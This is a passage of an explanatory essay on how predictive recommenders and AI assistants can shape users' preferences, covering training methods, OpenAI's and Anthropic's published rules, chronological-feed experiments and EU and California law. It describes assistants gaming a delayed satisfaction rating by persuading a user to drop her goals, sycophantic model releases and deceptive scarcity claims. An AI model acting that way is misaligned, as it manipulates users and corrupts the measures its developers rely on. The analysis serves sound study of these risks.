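The table compares the methods on the four ways in which better prediction can fail a user.

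| Method | Bad timing | Wrong target | Side-effect influence | Incentivised influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on survey answers | No help, and each survey interrupts | Helps, more so if the question comes later | No help | No help, and may reward making people easy to satisfy |
| Penalising preference shifts | No help | Little help, since it infers preferences from choices | Reduces it, along with welcome change | Reduces it |
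| Path-specific objectives | No help | No help | Little help | Removes the reward, if the estimates are good |
| Asking when the answer is worth it | Helps, if the cost of a question includes the interruption | Helps with the current request | No help | Helps while the person's goal stays fixed |
| Empowerment | Helps by making fewer suggestions | Avoids guessing goals, but can automate impulses | May take over more as habits narrow | Avoids rewarding approval, but has no safeguard for tastes |

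Bad timing is the easiest of the four problems to fix, because Horvitz's threshold and REVOIR's calculation both count interruption as a drawback, and people can quickly report whether they minded being interrupted. Side-effect influence is the hardest, because only the penalty on preference shifts acts on it directly, and that penalty applies to welcome changes, such as a new love of Georgian food, as much as to unwelcome ones, such as a burger habit.

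A developer could combine the methods, though fixing one problem can cause another. Suppose the dinner company stops counting orders and instead asks people after three months whether they are glad about what they ate. This is a much better target, but the assistant could raise its score by persuading the woman that deposits don't matter, as well as by helping her save for hers. Delayed ratings of a chatbot have the same problem.

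Adding a path-specific objective would remove the reward for persuading her, because training would score the three months by the preferences she would have had without the assistant's influence. It would also remove the reward for teaching her to enjoy cooking, if her new taste for it was the reason she was glad. To keep only the reward for teaching, the developers would have to tell the system which changes she would welcome. They could ask her at the start whether she wants to learn to cook and reward the assistant for teaching her if she says yes, but she can't approve in advance a change that hasn't occurred to her.

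## What developers' rules, user controls and the law require

Developers have no formula for working out which changes a person would welcome, but they can describe in ordinary language how an assistant should treat people, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in a constitution for its assistant, Claude.

### Published rules for ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a formal framework for how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. The 2025 versions forbid the assistant from steering users to serve its own agenda, for example by concealing relevant facts. It must not treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal, and it should not flatter people. In autumn 2025, OpenAI added a section discouraging replies that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

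*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is. People go back to such a person because they gain something from it, not because they feel compelled to. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve may not endorse relying on Claude in this way.

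This standard is close to considered interests, so Claude has to guess what people would endorse. Under the constitution, Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If the woman has told Claude about her deposit and then asks for a burger, Claude could reasonably mention the deposit once and order the burger. But Claude can't tell from the constitution whether she would want the same reminder on the next ten evenings.

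A company's models may not follow its published rules. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to the constitution's ideals. OpenAI began testing its models against the Model Spec with a mix of AI-generated and expert-reviewed prompts. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, early results showed an improvement on the previous year's systems, though OpenAI acknowledged room for more. OpenAI later released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, even though the Model Spec already discouraged flattery.

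Independent evidence is somewhat old. Anthropic's models had mixed results in HumanAgencyBench, but they were tested before the company published its constitution, so the results can't show whether the constitution has helped. A good test would compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the passages on reliance, but an outsider can't easily run one.

Both documents mainly govern how the model behaves, but a company makes many other decisions about its product. For example, a model could follow every rule in conversation while the company chose how many notifications to send based on how many users returned.

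### What users can switch off or rewrite

ChatGPT users can turn memory off or delete individual memories. If the woman turns memory off, the assistant stops using its notes about her nut allergy and her decision to save, as well as its note about burgers. Turning memory off doesn't change the model's training, and the models that sided with strangers in the Reddit disputes were sycophantic without a stored profile.

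Deleting only the note about burgers is more precise. But if the assistant can still read two years of delivery receipts, it may write the same note again next week. For the deletion to last, the assistant would also have to store an instruction not to make that inference again. She couldn't find such a note in a recommender that represents her as a row of numbers.

Users could also steer a feed by stating their goals in plain language, as *Bonsai* (2025) proposes. The woman might ask for pottery, cheap recipes and fewer arguments. The software would still have to predict which posts match her request, but she could correct that target herself without waiting for the developers. However, her request might be aspirational, like the order for *Lawrence of Arabia*, or out of date by March.

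Some people would rather have no prediction at all. In *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025), participants who used Mastodon, a social network that shows most posts in chronological order, generally preferred that order. They disliked engagement-based ranking partly because it gave them too little agency and transparency, though some missed having software that would move the most relevant posts to the top. Since participants had chosen a network with chronological feeds, their preferences may not be typical.

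### Experiments with chronological feeds

People use platforms less when their feeds aren't ranked by predicted engagement. *Bonsai* cites experiments from 2020 in which Meta tried semi-chronological feeds, and time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. At Twitter, a group of users who kept a chronological feed for a long period saw about 38% fewer posts per day. These figures don't show whether people were better off.

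In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election, while others kept the usual ranking. People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

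Chronological order favours accounts that post often, so it isn't neutral. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts, of which five post 40 times a day and the other 95 post once. The five accounts produce 200 of the 295 daily posts, or 68% of the feed. If those five are partisan news pages, replacing predictive ranking with chronological order will make most of the feed political, whether or not the user wants that.

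A later experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests that switching ranking off doesn't undo its effects. Researchers randomly assigned active users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks (*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, 2026). Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Switching from ranked to chronological had no comparable effect. Neither change affected partisanship or how people felt about the other side.

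This is partly because users of the ranked feed began to follow conservative activist accounts, and kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. So even though attitudes didn't change in the Facebook and Instagram experiment, ranking may have influenced those users earlier, since they had already been using ranked feeds. Similarly, if the woman turns off burger notifications in spring, she may keep ordering from the restaurants she saved in winter.

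Experiments on individuals can also miss effects on a whole network. The 2026 paper estimates that a chronological feed would consistently make online debate less segregated. Users would engage less on average, but would spread their attention more evenly across the accounts they already follow. This estimate comes from a network model, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed everyone's feed would be.

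### Turning prediction off or redirecting it

Re-ranking a feed can change attitudes in ways that turning off its ranking did not. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used software to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. People who saw fewer posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. Seeing more of these posts had the opposite effect. But the researchers chose how to change the feeds, so the experiment doesn't show that users would have asked for those changes.

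Other results also favour redirection, with reservations. A chronological feed would have shown the Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study fewer political tweets they didn't want, but also fewer of the other tweets they liked. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced the anger in their feeds, but it also showed them fewer tweets from political opponents.

Redirection therefore seems better when users can say what they want and check that they are getting it. An off switch makes more sense for someone who doesn't trust the company to interpret their wishes, or who wants to use the service less, because the company doesn't have to judge what they would want on reflection.

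The choice is different for assistants because they have no equivalent of chronological order. Without prediction, the dinner assistant could wait for requests or list restaurants by distance. It would stop pushing burgers, but it would no longer warn the woman about her passport. She might do better to switch off prediction for dinner and keep it for travel documents.

### European rules

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, and its AI Act regulates AI systems. The table lists the main rules on manipulation and personalisation.

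| Rule | Requirement | Who must comply | Does it cover a personal assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | Interfaces must not deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions | Online platforms, with an exemption for small firms | Usually not |
| DSA, Article 27 | Terms must explain in plain language the main criteria a recommender uses and any options for changing them | Online platforms, with the same exemption | Usually not |
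| DSA, Article 38 | Each recommender must have at least one option that isn't based on profiling | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Only if it is part of such a service |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | AI systems must not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | Companies and others that supply or professionally use AI systems in the EU | Yes |

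Under the DSA, an online platform stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public. An assistant that shows its answer only to the person who asked usually doesn't meet this definition. A food delivery app that publishes restaurants' menus probably does, so it would have to explain how it ranks restaurants, while an assistant that chose one from the same list might not. A chatbot that searches the web could count as a search engine. If it were large enough and the Commission designated it, Article 38 would apply, but Articles 25 and 27 would not.

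These articles also have limits. A platform can satisfy Article 38 with a list of the most popular videos in the country, because the list doesn't use a profile of the viewer. The option doesn't have to be chronological or the default. If a platform offers several options, Article 27 requires it to let people switch between them directly from the part of the service where the ranking appears. Article 25 excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, and those laws can apply to assistants too.

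The AI Act covers assistants of any size, but its ban is narrow. If the lunch assistant falsely warns that the salad is nearly sold out, it is being deceptive and may change what the woman orders, but one unwanted salad isn't significant harm. The same trick could well break the law if it led someone to move their pension into a bad investment. An assistant that narrows her tastes over a winter through accurate, openly labelled suggestions probably doesn't break the law. The ban has applied since February 2025.

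The first fine under the DSA was for deceptive design, not prediction. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) recounts that the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 and gave it three months to comply. One violation, under Article 25, concerned the blue checkmark, which had once shown that X had confirmed an account's identity but was now available to anonymous paying subscribers. The Commission calculated that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026).

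In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations could encourage compulsive use. In July, MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported findings against Facebook and Instagram over similar features. In November, the Commission made a second preliminary finding against TikTok, over what its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* calls the "rabbit hole effect" of the recommender. The Commission believes that TikTok's safeguards don't work and that the company needs to redesign the feed, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok rejects the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

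The TikTok cases concern a separate duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their designs. This duty may be more useful against harmful prediction than Articles 27 and 38, because it can require a company to change the feed, not just describe it or offer another one. But it doesn't apply to an assistant outside a designated service.

### California's law on personalised feeds

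California's SB 976 restricts "addictive feeds" for minors, which it defines as feeds that select or prioritise several pieces of user-generated media based on information associated with the user or their device. A company that knows a user is a minor needs a parent's verifiable consent to provide one. It must also let parents choose a default feed that isn't personalised and limit the time their child can spend on an addictive feed, with a default limit of one hour a day.

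Companies challenged the law as a restriction on free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court allowed most of it to take effect while the case continued, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025). The court placed feeds on a spectrum from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect "users' revealed preferences to them", and left each company to argue its own case.

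Meta, TikTok and Google then asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to block the state's rules on personalised feeds. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He held that the companies had not shown that their feeds express a message. The feeds relied on predictions of what would keep each user engaged, so he called a feed "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains his example of a platform that promotes cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because its managers think cats are good.

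The comparison with a mirror poorly describes how feeds affect people, because a feed can change the interests it reflects, as the experiment on X suggests. But the judge's ruling doesn't depend on feeds being harmless. He was deciding whether the companies express something through their feeds, and a feed can influence people without expressing a message.

Mackey (2026), writing on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that the law also restricts teenagers' rights by stopping them from relying on tools that help them find other people's speech. The law's definition is broad. The law lets a teenager ask for a particular video or creator, but a feed that followed the instruction "more pottery, fewer arguments" might still count as addictive, because it would use information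 the teenager had provided. A law meant to turn off prediction for minors could therefore also prevent them from adjusting what a feed predicts they want.

MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reported later in August that the judge had also refused to block the law during the companies' appeal. In September the companies asked the appeals court to block it, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). A stricter California law, AB 1709, is due to ban addictive feeds and autoplay for under-16s from 1 January 2027. The three companies sued to block it in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*. On 3 December, Atkins (2026) reported in *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits* that the state would not voluntarily delay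 enforcement.

Neither law would do much about a dinner assistant. SB 976 covers media that users have generated or shared, while an assistant mostly writes its own suggestions, and the woman is an adult.

### Who has to change the settings

Controls help only those who use them, and people tend to keep default settings. Suppose 3% of a service's users find and use an option that cuts 20 minutes a day of use they would have regretted. The average saving across all users is 0.6 minutes a day. If the company made this option the default, and 70% of users kept it and benefited equally, the average would be 14 minutes. A company that offers the option but hides it can claim to respect users' choices while losing almost no engagement.

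The Commission's case against TikTok supports this objection. According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, the Commission found that screen-time tools and parental controls did not seem to reduce the risks effectively because they were easy to dismiss or overlook. Mondaq's *Major Platform Hit With DSA Breach* adds that some were too complex for parents to set up. A reminder that can be dismissed with one tap is also unlikely to help people who have trouble leaving an app.

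Better defaults put more of the burden on the company. A settlement with US states in August 2026 requires Meta to set a two-hour daily limit for under-18s by default, according to IBTimes UK. Teenagers can choose a feed without algorithmic ranking, and parents can make it the default.

But a default is also a choice made for people who never think about it, and turning prediction off for everyone would remove recommendations that many adults value. The case for a protective default is strongest when the user is a child, when a mistake is hard to reverse, or when people often regret the existing setting. For ordinary decisions, an assistant could ask without preselecting an answer. On the first evening, it could ask the woman whether she wants meal suggestions every late night, only when she asks, or never. It could then keep her answer until she changes it, and ask once more after three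 months, when she has had time to see how the suggestions affect her dinners and savings.
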